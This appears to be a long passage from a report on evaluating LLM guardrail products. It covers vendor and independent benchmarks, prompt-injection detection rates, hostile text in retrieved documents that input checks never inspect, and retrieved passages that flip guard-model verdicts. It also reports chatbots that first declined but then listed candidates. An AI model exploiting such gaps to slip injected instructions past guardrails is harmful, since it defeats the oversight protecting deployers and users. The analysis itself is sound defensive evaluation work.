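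The paper's explanations for false blocks are also inconsistent. In the analysis, Li and colleagues attribute the low scores on harmless prompts to the difficulty of the data, not to any deficiency in the guardrails. In the conclusion, they say Azure's low score reflects a common deficiency in guardrails. Azure allowed eight fewer harmless prompts than DKnownAI.

A vendor can also influence a ranking through the scoring formula. *CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from the guardrail vendor White Circle, multiplies several accuracy scores and applies a penalty for slowness. A perfect but slow model can score at most 0.7. A fast model with F1 scores of 0.85 on two measures would score about 0.72 and rank above it. A speed penalty is defensible because speed matters to customers, but White Circle chose how large to make it. The company also released the leaderboard alongside two models of its own,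 which it says beat products from Google, Meta and OpenAI on all key metrics.

The same product can do very well in one test and very badly in another. The counts in Li and colleagues' table give Amazon's guardrail an F1 score of about 0.92. In *Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the vendor GuardionAI, it scored 0.11 and came last, while GuardionAI's own product came first with 0.86. The two tests used different prompts and perhaps different settings, so both figures may be accurate. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation for a library of guardrails, tags every score with its test conditions. Mozilla.ai's software treats two scores as comparable only if those conditions match, including the dataset version. By that rule, a buyer can't use either test to check the other.

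### A good rank on somebody else's benchmark

Vendors can gain credibility by using a test they didn't design. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announces that IBM's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built from 40 datasets. IBM's top four models scored 85% or 86%, and the best model from another company scored 82%. The researchers published GuardBench before IBM released the models, so they can't have designed it to suit those models.

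This is considerably better evidence than a ranking IBM had compiled itself. Still, only five of the 40 datasets were new, so developers of any of the ranked models could have trained on the others. An IBM researcher said it was good to see the models do well on benchmarks IBM hadn't tested them on. That suggests IBM didn't tune the models to those benchmarks, but the training data could still have included them. The announcement doesn't include who ran the models, the thresholds they used, or the false-block rates.

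IBM also chose whether to announce the rank. A company whose models ranked low would probably not have announced it, so buyers mostly hear about benchmarks from the companies that did well on them. The third-placed model, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, got only about half of Young's 145 new prompts right. Young's study is one small test, but a buyer who relied on IBM's announcement would not have expected that result.

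### Strictest settings and default settings

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, compares the built-in filters of three cloud platforms and includes none of the company's own products. The testers put the same language model behind every platform's filters so that differences between models would not distort the comparison. They turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting, then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 attacks. They finished testing before 10 March 2025.

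The first platform's input filter stopped 65 of the attacks and blocked one harmless prompt. The second stopped 112 attacks and blocked six harmless prompts. The third stopped 114 attacks but blocked 131 harmless prompts, 95 of which were questions about mathematics. It stopped two more attacks than the second platform's filter but blocked 125 more harmless prompts.

The output filters caught at most two harmful replies on any platform. Unit 42 rightly warns against reading that as a detection rate, because the model often refused on its own, so the filter had no harmful reply to catch.

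The choice of attacks also limits the results. Unit 42 took them from a public collection of 300 and kept only those that people had judged successful in earlier tests. A platform that stopped 53% of these more difficult attacks might stop a much larger share of ordinary ones.

Palo Alto Networks has no obvious reason to favour one of the three platforms over another, but it sells AI security products and gains if readers conclude that built-in filters are not enough. Unit 42 also left out the platforms' names to avoid bias from readers' assumptions. As a result, a company that uses one of the platforms can't tell which result applies to it, and the platform's owner has little reason to point out a mistake.

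At a milder setting, the third platform might have stopped blocking questions about mathematics. Unlike Unit 42, the consultancy Wavestone tested products in their default configurations. Its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* covers nine products, tested on a set of prompts of which about a third were malicious. The filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had F1 scores above 80%. Guardrails AI and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails flagged every prompt as malicious, while LLM Guard flagged none.

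Testing guardrail frameworks with their default settings seems fair and shows what a careless customer would get, but the frameworks are meant to be configured, and a shop would quickly notice if its assistant rejected every message. LLM Guard, which let everything through in Wavestone's test, had caught 60% of the attacks in the Edinburgh test from the prompts alone. NeMo Guardrails reached almost 99% detection in NVIDIA's own test with several layers of checks. These results depend more on the setups than on the products. The F1 score also hides how bad the worst setup was, because a guardrail that blocks everything still scores about 0.5 when a third of the prompts are malicious.

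Wavestone recommends configuring guardrails for each use. When it varied the sensitivity of Amazon's and Google's filters, it found the usual trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. A test at a single setting, whether the default or the strictest, probably doesn't show how the product would perform at the setting a buyer would use.

### The dispute over chatbots' voting answers

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, testers and a company disagreed publicly about whether a test had covered the product people use. The test examined chatbots' answers rather than guardrail software, but the same disagreement can arise over any guardrail. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on the study, which the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran on seven chatbots for a nonprofit called Innovating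 for the Public Good (IFPG). In October, 13.9% of the answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the research through its developer interface, which lets other companies' software use Claude, and that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. IFPG answered that it had compared responses from the developer interface and the website and found them similar.

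The objection is serious in principle, because the instructions and checks around a model can differ between the two routes. For example, Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on its own site to improve answers to people who ask how they should vote. But Anthropic knew which safeguards run where, and it said only that some "may" have been inactive. A filter for harmful content would probably not have corrected a wrong registration deadline, though a feature that sent voters to an official source might have. IFPG described its comparison as internal, and results it called "comparable" could still differ considerably. Publishing the two sets of answers side by side would do much to settle the question. The public evidence favors the testers, because they at least checked whether the two routes gave different answers.

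NPR ran its own smaller test, in which four of five chatbots first declined but eventually produced lists of candidates to consider. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is probably true, and it is a reason not to treat NPR's results as a rate for ordinary conversations. Anthropic reported that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of its US conversations in one week of September. But a test of a safeguard has to include the requests the safeguard is meant to handle, however rare they are.

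Companies have objected to a test's configuration before. In early 2024, experts rated as inaccurate half of the answers that several AI models gave to voters' questions. Those testers, too, had used developer interfaces, and they acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, Meta responded that its Llama 2 was a model for developers, not one the public would use to ask about elections.

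Meta's defence would be irrelevant to the shop, because the shop is one of those developers. It would build its assistant on a developer interface and might get none of the safeguards that a company adds to its own website. A test through that interface may be more informative for a business customer, even if it is unfair to the public chatbot.

### What each side can see

Outside testers often find problems that a system's developers miss. NASA writes in its software engineering handbook that serious problems surfaced in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, even though its best engineers had worked on them. It credits new tools and perspectives with finding such problems. A team that built a guardrail to recognise certain attacks will tend to think of those same attacks when it writes the test.

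Vendors have advantages, however. They can test a new version before any customer depends on it, while outsiders usually have to wait for its release and then need months to publish. Unit 42's results and the Edinburgh scores both describe products as they were more than a year and a half ago. A vendor can also see the raw scores behind each decision and use them to calculate detection and false blocks at every threshold. An outsider who receives only "allow" or "block" has to rerun the test at each setting, if the product has settings. A vendor's engineers also know how to set the product up. IEEE recognises the value of testers who already know the system, even though it rates their independence low.

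IEEE's advice on reusing software written by others applies well to guardrail buyers. A buyer that can't see inside the software can send its own inputs and check the outputs, or review the developer's test results. Testing from outside covers the software as it is but can miss errors that don't show in the output. Reviewing the developer's results gives more insight into the design, but only as far as the developer's tests went, and IEEE notes that it is not fully independent. IEEE suggests combining methods that have different weaknesses. The shop could use the vendor's figures to see what the guardrail can do when experts set it up, and an outside test to see whether it handles prompts that the vendor didn't choose.

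Testers and vendors could also divide the work better than they usually do. The vendor would configure its product for a stated use, such as a support chat that can cancel orders, and document the settings. The testers would then send prompts of their own that the vendor had never seen, and publish the results whatever they were. Since the vendor chose the settings, it could hardly complain about the configuration.

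### Permission to publish

Contracts can restrict what testers and customers publish. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, lists a ban on publishing benchmarks in the terms of the video-generation company Luma AI. ConductAtlas says that the record does not judge whether the clause is enforceable, and that the clause's practical effect may vary by jurisdiction.

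Luma AI doesn't sell guardrails, but a clause like this in a guardrail vendor's terms would make the public evidence more favorable than the product deserves, because good results would be published with the vendor's permission and customers would keep bad ones private. A buyer should check for such a clause before treating the absence of bad reviews as a good sign.

The testing company may hold similar power. The *Master Services Agreement* of Mindgard, an AI security testing firm, lets customers use its test results only for their own internal network security. Customers may not share any result, or even a summary, with a third party without Mindgard's written consent, with exceptions such as legally required disclosures. Secrecy can be sensible, since a list of successful attacks would help attackers. But under these terms, a shop that paid for a test of its assistant might need permission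 to show the results to a business partner. A guardrail vendor that paid for a test of its product could truthfully tell buyers that it was not free to share the report, and buyers could then ask whether it had requested consent.

Restrictions can also protect buyers. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, lets others use the name of its safety benchmark, AILuminate, only to refer accurately to the benchmark or to official results on its website. Its terms deal separately with unofficial results. Without such rules, a company could run the questions itself, repeat the run until it liked the score, and advertise that score as an AILuminate result. However, the rules also give the benchmark's owner some control over how other people describe their findings.

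### Laboratories and shared tests

Bodies outside the guardrail industry already do some of what a testing laboratory would do. The Joint Research Centre built a common benchmark for guard models, and MLCommons publishes official results for AI systems. Vendors' reluctance to take part left six of the 13 products out of Palit and Woods's study. They point to MITRE, an American organisation that evaluates security products, as the kind of body that could persuade such vendors to join. A vendor that can easily ignore two academics would look bad if it stayed out of a test that all its rivals had joined.

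Vendors may still refuse to hand over their products. *AgentShield Benchmark*, a small independent project, proposes a way to test products without giving testers access to them. The vendor submits a digital fingerprint of its model, which commits it to that version. The organiser then reveals a random number that determines which test cases the vendor must run. The vendor runs them on its own computers and returns a digitally signed record. The project says this prevents vendors from picking favourable cases, altering results or swapping in another model.

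The scheme would deal with several kinds of cheating, but random selection helps less if the vendor has already seen the whole pool of cases and tuned its product to them. Random selection also can't show that the cases suit a particular customer. A fingerprint of the model doesn't identify the threshold and policy the vendor used unless it covers those too.

If a vendor says that an accredited laboratory has tested its guardrail, the shop should ask for the laboratory's scope of accreditation, which lists the tests an authority has found it competent to perform. Accreditation covers only those tests. A laboratory with an excellent record in testing encryption may have no accredited method for measuring how many prompt injections a guardrail stops.

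## Does a validated design make a particular deployment safe?

A shop that buys a validated design receives test results from somebody else's installation. To get from those results to the conclusion that its own assistant is safe, it needs an argument with six premises:

1. The reference deployment passed its tests.
2. Those tests covered what this organisation needs.
3. The organisation's installation matches the tested configuration where it matters.
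4. Its users, languages, documents and attackers resemble the ones in the tests.
5. All this remains true.
6. The failures that remain are tolerable here.

If all six premises are true, it is reasonable to conclude that the deployment is safe enough. But the vendor's tests directly support only the first. Someone who is 90% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should be about 53% confident in all six, because $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. The right figure may well be higher, because the premises aren't independent, since a team that is careful about one will probably be careful about the others. If a premise is false, the deployment may still be safe, but the vendor's tests can't show that it is, and the organisation needs its own evidence.

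### Passing the tests

The vendor is best placed to establish the first premise, and a published list of named tests and results, like Cisco's, is good evidence for it. But even in Atlanta, "passed its tests" needs qualifying, because the guardrail missed a credential and Cisco's tool couldn't run the multi-message attacks.

A pass on one run may also become a fail on the next. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, an experiment on Mozilla.ai's blog, the testers ran FlowJudge, a small model that scores text against written criteria, three times on the same set of proposed tool calls. Its overall scores barely changed, with a recall of 52% every time, but its verdicts on individual calls changed a lot. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.26 between runs. FlowJudge gave one correct call a 1, then a 2, then a 1, when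 it deserved a 2. A vendor that measures a judge's rate on thousands of cases will therefore probably get a similar rate if it repeats the test, even if many individual verdicts change.

### A hospital and a games company

If a hospital and a games company install identical systems, with the same guardrail, policy and thresholds, the vendor's test results apply equally to both.

The hospital and the games company have identical installations, but the tests could cover what one of them needs and not what the other needs. If a player asks the games company's assistant for the best way to kill the guards without anyone noticing, the company wants it to answer, but a filter for violent content might block the question. If a patient asks the hospital's assistant how many painkillers are dangerous, the assistant needs to pass the conversation to a nurse rather than simply refuse, because the patient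 may be a worried parent or somebody who has just taken an overdose. The worst failure for the hospital is showing one patient's record to another, and a test that uses text formatted like a Social Security number doesn't cover the hospital's own record numbers. For the games company, it is letting a teenager talk the assistant into handing over somebody else's account.

The best argument for the second premise is that many needs are shared. Nearly every organisation wants to block prompt injections and protect personal data, and a vendor with hundreds of customers has seen more attacks than any one hospital. Tests of these shared needs are useful, but the needs they leave out can be more serious. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, another experiment from Mozilla.ai's blog, tested guardrails for chatbots that answer asylum seekers' questions. A political refugee who follows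 advice to contact their home country's embassy can face persecution, arrest or deportation, yet that advice looks harmless under a general safety policy.

Ordinary businesses face less dramatic versions of this problem. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an insurer's assistant, "My dog broke his leg." The customer may be asking about pet insurance, which the assistant should discuss, or asking for veterinary advice, which the insurer may not want it to give. A vendor can't decide in advance how every insurer's assistant should handle such a message.

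Vendors can fairly reply that customers are free to change the policy. Customers should adapt it to their needs, but each change also moves the installation further from the configuration the vendor tested.

### Carrying the design to another site

Cisco makes a serious argument that its design is portable to a customer's building because the parts that matter most "use identity and labels, not addresses".

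A traditional network rule might allow the program at one numerical address to contact the program at another, so the rule becomes wrong if either program moves to a different server and its address changes. In Atlanta, every program has labels for things like its name and role, and the network software, Cilium, turns those labels into an identity number. The rules refer to the labels, so they still apply when a program restarts elsewhere with a new address. According to Cisco, these rules contain no addresses, and the guardrail can attach to whichever shared gateway a site uses. A team using the design at another site replaces local details, such as address ranges and cluster names, and keeps the structure. Cisco concludes that others can take the same approach to another site "without weakening the security argument".

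This is good engineering, and it removes a common source of mistakes in copied configurations. It supports the claim that the same rules will apply to the same roles in a second building. But the rules still depend on people and software at the new site:

- Somebody has to label every program correctly and give each new group of AI programs its own default-deny rule, which Cisco itself has yet to test.
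- The cluster name is one of the local facts that a new team replaces. If two of the monitoring components have different names for the same cluster, the screen that displays network traffic stays empty, with no obvious error.
- The new site's gateway may not pass on the identity of the original user. Every attack then appears to come from the gateway itself, and alert rules that count attacks from each source become useless.
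- A team that uses different network software has to translate the rules. In Cilium's format, an empty rule allows nothing. In the standard Kubernetes format, an empty rule in the same place allows everything.

More importantly, labels determine which programs may contact which others. They don't affect whether the guardrail recognises an attack in the text it receives. If Cisco's argument is right, every prompt in the second building will reach a guardrail, but that guardrail may have different detectors switched on or work less well on that building's prompts.

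### Hostile text that the guardrail never inspects

A perfect copy of a design also copies its gaps. In Atlanta, passages from the document store reach the model after the input check has run. Suppose that a guardrail stops 95% of the hostile text it inspects, but 40% of the hostile text arrives in documents that it never inspects. The input check then stops at most

$$0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.57$$

or 57% of the total. It would stop less if some messages also found a way around the gateway. The 40% is invented. A company whose staff write all its documents might have a much lower share, and one whose assistant searches incoming email might have a higher one.

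A better detector on the same input can't help much, because even a perfect one would stop only 60% of attacks. Inspecting the documents as well could help a great deal if the detector works on documents. In an experiment on agents, Mozilla.ai tested two prompt-injection detectors, Sentinel and PIGuard, on BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in realistic material such as emails and tables. The detectors performed about equally well on the emails, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.86. On the tables, PIGuard caught 94% of the attacks, while Sentinel caught 2%.

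The next table adds these detection rates to the invented example.

| Check on the retrieved documents | Attacks in documents stopped | All hostile text stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57% |
| Sentinel, if the documents are tables | 2% | 58% |
| Sentinel, if the documents are emails | 82% | 90% |
| PIGuard, if the documents are tables | 94% | 95% |

The last three rows would all appear as the same box in an architecture diagram. A buyer who had seen only the email results could not have known which detector would fail on tables.

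The published precision and recall imply that PIGuard also flagged about a quarter of the benign prompts, although *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* describes it as permissive enough to let them through. The benign examples were ordinary prompts, not emails or tables, so the experiment doesn't show how many benign documents PIGuard would block.

### Ariane 5's inherited software

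On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to software that engineers had reused from the previous rocket, Ariane 4, because it had worked well there.

The software ran in the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One routine calculated a number related to horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 32,767. Early in its flight, Ariane 5 followed a different path from Ariane 4 and reached considerably higher horizontal speeds, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, and it did. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the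 same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The steering computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 5, the routine served no purpose after lift-off. The Board presumed that the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

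In terms of the six premises, the installation matched the tested configuration very closely, but the inputs differed from those tested. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements. The supplier therefore met its specification, and nobody fed the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight, a test that would have exposed the fault. The full-system simulations were originally going to include the real units' electronics and software, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in assuming that such equipment "had been validated by qualification on its own, or by previous use".

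The comparison with guardrails has limits. A company can offer its assistant to fifty customers and watch what happens, but a rocket launch can't be tried on a small scale. The Ariane software also failed completely once a number passed a fixed limit, while a guardrail usually gets worse gradually, which does less damage at once but is harder to notice. Two lessons still apply. A second copy of the same guardrail will tend to miss the same attacks, just as the backup unit failed on the same number. The Board also thought that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its operating limits, which would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's flight path. For a guardrail, such a statement might list the languages, document types and message lengths that the vendor tested.

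The European Space Agency acknowledged in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the tests "were not sufficiently representative". It promised to simulate real flight paths on the unit's electronics and to use real equipment in system tests wherever possible.

### Dutch and Farsi

A guardrail's operating conditions are mainly the text that people send it. The AI company ML6 tested four guardrail products on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful, and published the results in June 2026. The prompts included injections, attempts to get around company policies, and ordinary business questions. ML6 used each product's default security settings or similar ones.

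| Product | Harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% |
| Azure Content Safety with Prompt Shield | 63.8% | 10.9% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% |

Amazon's product missed two thirds of the harmful prompts. Google's stopped about as many harmful prompts as Cisco's but blocked nearly twice as many harmless ones. As an example of the language problem, Sendín notes that a filter built for English may flag many ordinary Dutch questions because they contain "hoe", the Dutch word for "how".

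However, the benchmark doesn't show how much of the error comes from the language, because ML6 didn't report results for the same prompts in English. Amazon's product stopped 87% of the attacks in Li and colleagues' comparison, but that comparison used different prompts and perhaps different settings. Sendín, whose benchmark put Cisco's product first on F1 score, also lists Cisco among past industry collaborations. This makes a repeat by somebody else more valuable, though it isn't evidence of bias.

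A Dutch company considering the Atlanta design could learn more about detection from ML6's 84.3% figure than from Cisco's handful of test prompts. But it couldn't assume the figure would apply to its own deployment, because the figure is for near-default settings and the company may need other detectors, use another release of AI Defense or receive different attacks.

Translating a guardrail's policy can also change how the guardrail behaves. In Mozilla.ai's asylum experiment, the testers wrote 30 questions in English, translated them into Farsi, and collected answers to all 60 from each of three language models. They had three guardrails evaluate every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under its Farsi translation. Since the two policies meant the same thing, the scores should have matched. For Glider, a model that scores answers on a five-point scale, the two scores differed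 by at least two points for 78 of the 180 answers. Glider criticised one answer for misusing terms that the answer didn't contain.

FlowJudge's scores differed by that much for only 3 of the 180, which is the best evidence here that a guardrail can work consistently across languages. But *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* warns that this may reflect leniency. FlowJudge gave most answers high marks in both languages, and a guardrail that approves nearly everything will look consistent. The experiment was also small. One person supplied the human scores for comparison, and the testers ran Glider and FlowJudge only once.

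A guardrail that only reads text can't check some local facts. When the testers asked how long an Iranian in Milan has to appeal against a refused asylum claim, the language models gave inconsistent answers of around 15 or 30 days. FlowJudge couldn't look up Italian law, yet it approved answers as factual and fully compliant. One remedy is to let the guardrail search the web. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports a session in which 35 conference participants compared judges with and without search tools. The two kinds of judge agreed on 90% of verdicts, though in one case a search exposed a factual error that the judge without tools had missed. Both judges may also have been wrong on some of the verdicts where they agreed.

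### Harmless documents that change the verdict

A guardrail's verdict on a message can depend on the text around it, as Palit and Woods found when they added an application's instructions to each prompt. The documents retrieved in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can have a similar effect even if nobody has tampered with them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five relevant Wikipedia passages attached. Three of the models were versions of Llama Guard, and two were general-purpose OpenAI models instructed to act as guardrails.

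On average, the passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of the requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, changed its verdict on 24%. A single passage was enough to cause most of these changes. When the same models judged a language model's replies instead of users' requests, 8.4% of the verdicts changed.

With harmless requests, the passages changed about 14% of the verdicts, and two thirds of those changes were corrections. She and colleagues suggest that the models may associate calm, informative text with safe content. Overall, adding the passages has much the same effect as raising the threshold, with fewer false blocks and more misses, even though the setting stays the same.

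The obvious fixes helped little. Telling the models to ignore the passages reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes went from right to wrong. Letting the larger OpenAI model reason for longer lowered its rate of changed verdicts by only about half a percentage point for requests and 1.5 points for replies.

The input check in Atlanta currently avoids this effect because it judges the user's message before the system adds any documents. Cisco's planned inspection after retrieval would close the gap in coverage but expose the guardrail to the effect. Keeping the first check and adding the second would probably be wise, so that a harmless passage can't undo a correct block, though two checks will produce more false blocks than one. She and colleagues tested only five models, with Wikipedia as the only source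 of passages, so Cisco's detectors may be less susceptible to the effect. We can't tell from the Atlanta results, because Cisco hasn't built the second check yet.

### A sepsis model at other hospitals

Medicine is a closer precedent than rocketry because outsiders have tested a commercial medical detector, with a score and a threshold, at several sites. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives.

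Such a model is usually measured by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays.

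Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes alone, which was imprecise and not what matters to patients. So Epic's tests may have been accurate without covering what a hospital needs. The first model also used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

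Michigan's result didn't hold at every hospital either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (the top of Epic's own range) in outside tests of the first model. A hospital at the upper end could have correctly concluded that Epic's figures applied to it.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version uses a different kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own records. This local training was part of Epic's remedy for the model's poor transfer between hospitals.

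It seems to have worked. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The study found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same health systems. The table shows the results when the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

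| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Visits without sepsis flagged | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

To reach the same detection rate, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, and Michigan's false-alarm rate was about four times MetroHealth's. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, because it left the four sites running slightly different models. The patients also differed, since Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres with more complicated cases, and Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting infections that patients arrive with than those that begin in hospital.

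The results may also make the model look somewhat better than it is, because its alerts were already reaching doctors, who might have ordered more of the tests that the researchers used to identify sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Keeping it true and living with the failures

The fifth premise, that all this remains true, is most likely to hold when a company runs everything on its own servers, because it can freeze every version. But the Ariane software had also hardly changed when it failed. Freezing the installation preserves its match with the tested configuration, but the customers, documents and attackers still change, and updating the guardrail to keep up with them breaks the match.

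The sixth premise is that the remaining failures are tolerable. That depends on how much harm a failure causes, which varies with what the assistant can do and who is using it. The argument for the premise is sensible, since no guardrail is perfect, human staff also make mistakes, and a vendor's default settings may reflect what many customers have found acceptable. But it doesn't account for these differences in harm.

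ML6's rates for Amazon's and Google's products show how large the difference can be. If those rates held for an organisation that receives 100,000 messages, 100 of them hostile, Google's product would stop about 52 more attacks than Amazon's but wrongly block about 8,600 more legitimate messages. That is roughly 165 extra false blocks for each extra attack stopped, so choosing Google's product makes sense only if a missed attack is at least 165 times as bad as a wrongly blocked message.

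For the games company, a missed attack may mean an embarrassing screenshot, which probably isn't worth 165 annoyed players. For the hospital, it may mean that a stranger reads somebody's diagnosis, which could well be worth 165 interruptions if every blocked patient immediately reaches a member of staff. If blocked patients get only a stock refusal, some of those 165 blocks could themselves be dangerous. A test in a vendor's laboratory can't determine which of these describes the hospital. (At these rates, either organisation might prefer Cisco's product, which stopped nearly as many attacks as Google's with far fewer false blocks.)

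### What transfers to a new site

The results of a validated design differ a great deal in how well they apply elsewhere.

| Result | How well it transfers | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The components work together | Well | Different versions or hardware |
| Capacity of given hardware | Well, for a similar workload | More users or longer documents |
| The guardrail is in the path | Partly | The gateway, labels and attached policies |
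| Detection and false-block rates | Poorly | Language, documents, attacks, detectors and thresholds |
| The remaining risk is tolerable | Hardly at all | What the assistant can do, and to whom |

Compatibility transfers well because the components behave much the same at any site. For example, Cisco found that installation fails if the administrator leaves out Cilium's setup files, and other teams can rely on that finding. Teams usually notice mistakes of this kind at once, but not always. If the credential for downloading models is missing, the software keeps retrying without reporting a problem.

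Some capacity results are just as dependable. In Atlanta, the largest language model occupied about 140 gigabytes of memory, so it needed two of the 96-gigabyte graphics processors, and it will need two of them elsewhere. Speeds depend more on the circumstances. ML6's 80,000 prompts took about ten minutes with Cisco's product and two hours with Amazon's, but Sendín cautions that these times reflect the benchmark's settings and rate limits.

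Whether the guardrail is in the path depends partly on structure, which Cisco's labels help preserve, and partly on local work, such as attaching a policy to each application. The vendor's result gives a new team good reason to expect that the arrangement can work, but the team still has to check its own gateway.

Detection and false-block rates transfer poorly, as the sepsis thresholds and Sentinel's results show. Comparisons between products can transfer a little better. Epic's second model beat its first at all four health systems, even though performance varied widely. But Sentinel and PIGuard were nearly tied on emails and far apart on tables, so comparisons don't always transfer either.

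A failure at one site is often better evidence about other sites than a success is. For example, an installation with the same active detectors as the one in Atlanta will also miss credentials. A blocked prompt injection is much weaker evidence about the next site, because an attacker there may word the injection differently or put it in a document.

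## How an organisation validates a guardrail for its own use

Detection and false-block rates transfer poorly from one site to another, so an organisation that adopts a validated design has to measure them itself. It can validate the guardrail for its own use in eight steps:

1. State the harms to prevent and the error rates it can tolerate.
2. Record how its installation differs from the reference design.
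3. Check that no route avoids the guardrail and that the system stops safely when the guardrail fails.
4. Build a labelled test set from its own traffic and threats.
5. Test the guardrail.
6. Run it in observe-only mode, in which it records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing.
7. Decide whether to switch it on.
8. Monitor it, and repeat the tests when something changes.

This section uses the example of an invented bank that has built a support assistant on a validated design. Customers can use the assistant to ask about fees, look up their own transactions, freeze a card and prepare a payment.

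### An argument that somebody can check

These steps borrow from work on a bigger danger, the use of powerful AI models to cause serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI companies' safeguards prevent this. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state their requirements, list their safeguards, document evidence that the safeguards work and plan regular reassessments. Developers should do all of this before deciding whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also wants third parties to gather the evidence or review it.

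The decision needs an argument as well as results. Engineers in dangerous industries write a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes this definition and applies it to AI. Under this definition, a safety case for a guardrail must cover a particular application and environment, not the guardrail in general.

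Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They split the main claim into smaller ones until a test or an expert could support each of them. Four of the smaller claims apply to the bank with little change:

- The test requests represent the harmful requests that real users would make.
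- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the live system.
- The testers are at least as skilled and well equipped as the likely attackers, and have good reason to try hard.
- The organisation will notice a growing risk and correct it in time.

A safety case can't turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Several claims in this safety case rest only on expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues describe their model of the risk as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The format is still useful because a colleague who disagrees can point to the exact claim that seems wrong.

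### Harms and tolerable rates

The bank's worst cases are showing one customer's transactions to another and preparing a payment to a fraudster. It also has to avoid refusing to help someone whose card has just been stolen. For a fuller list, it could start from the six risks in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026): factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security leaks, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. A guardrail against attacks covers only some of these, so the bank should record which other controls cover the rest.

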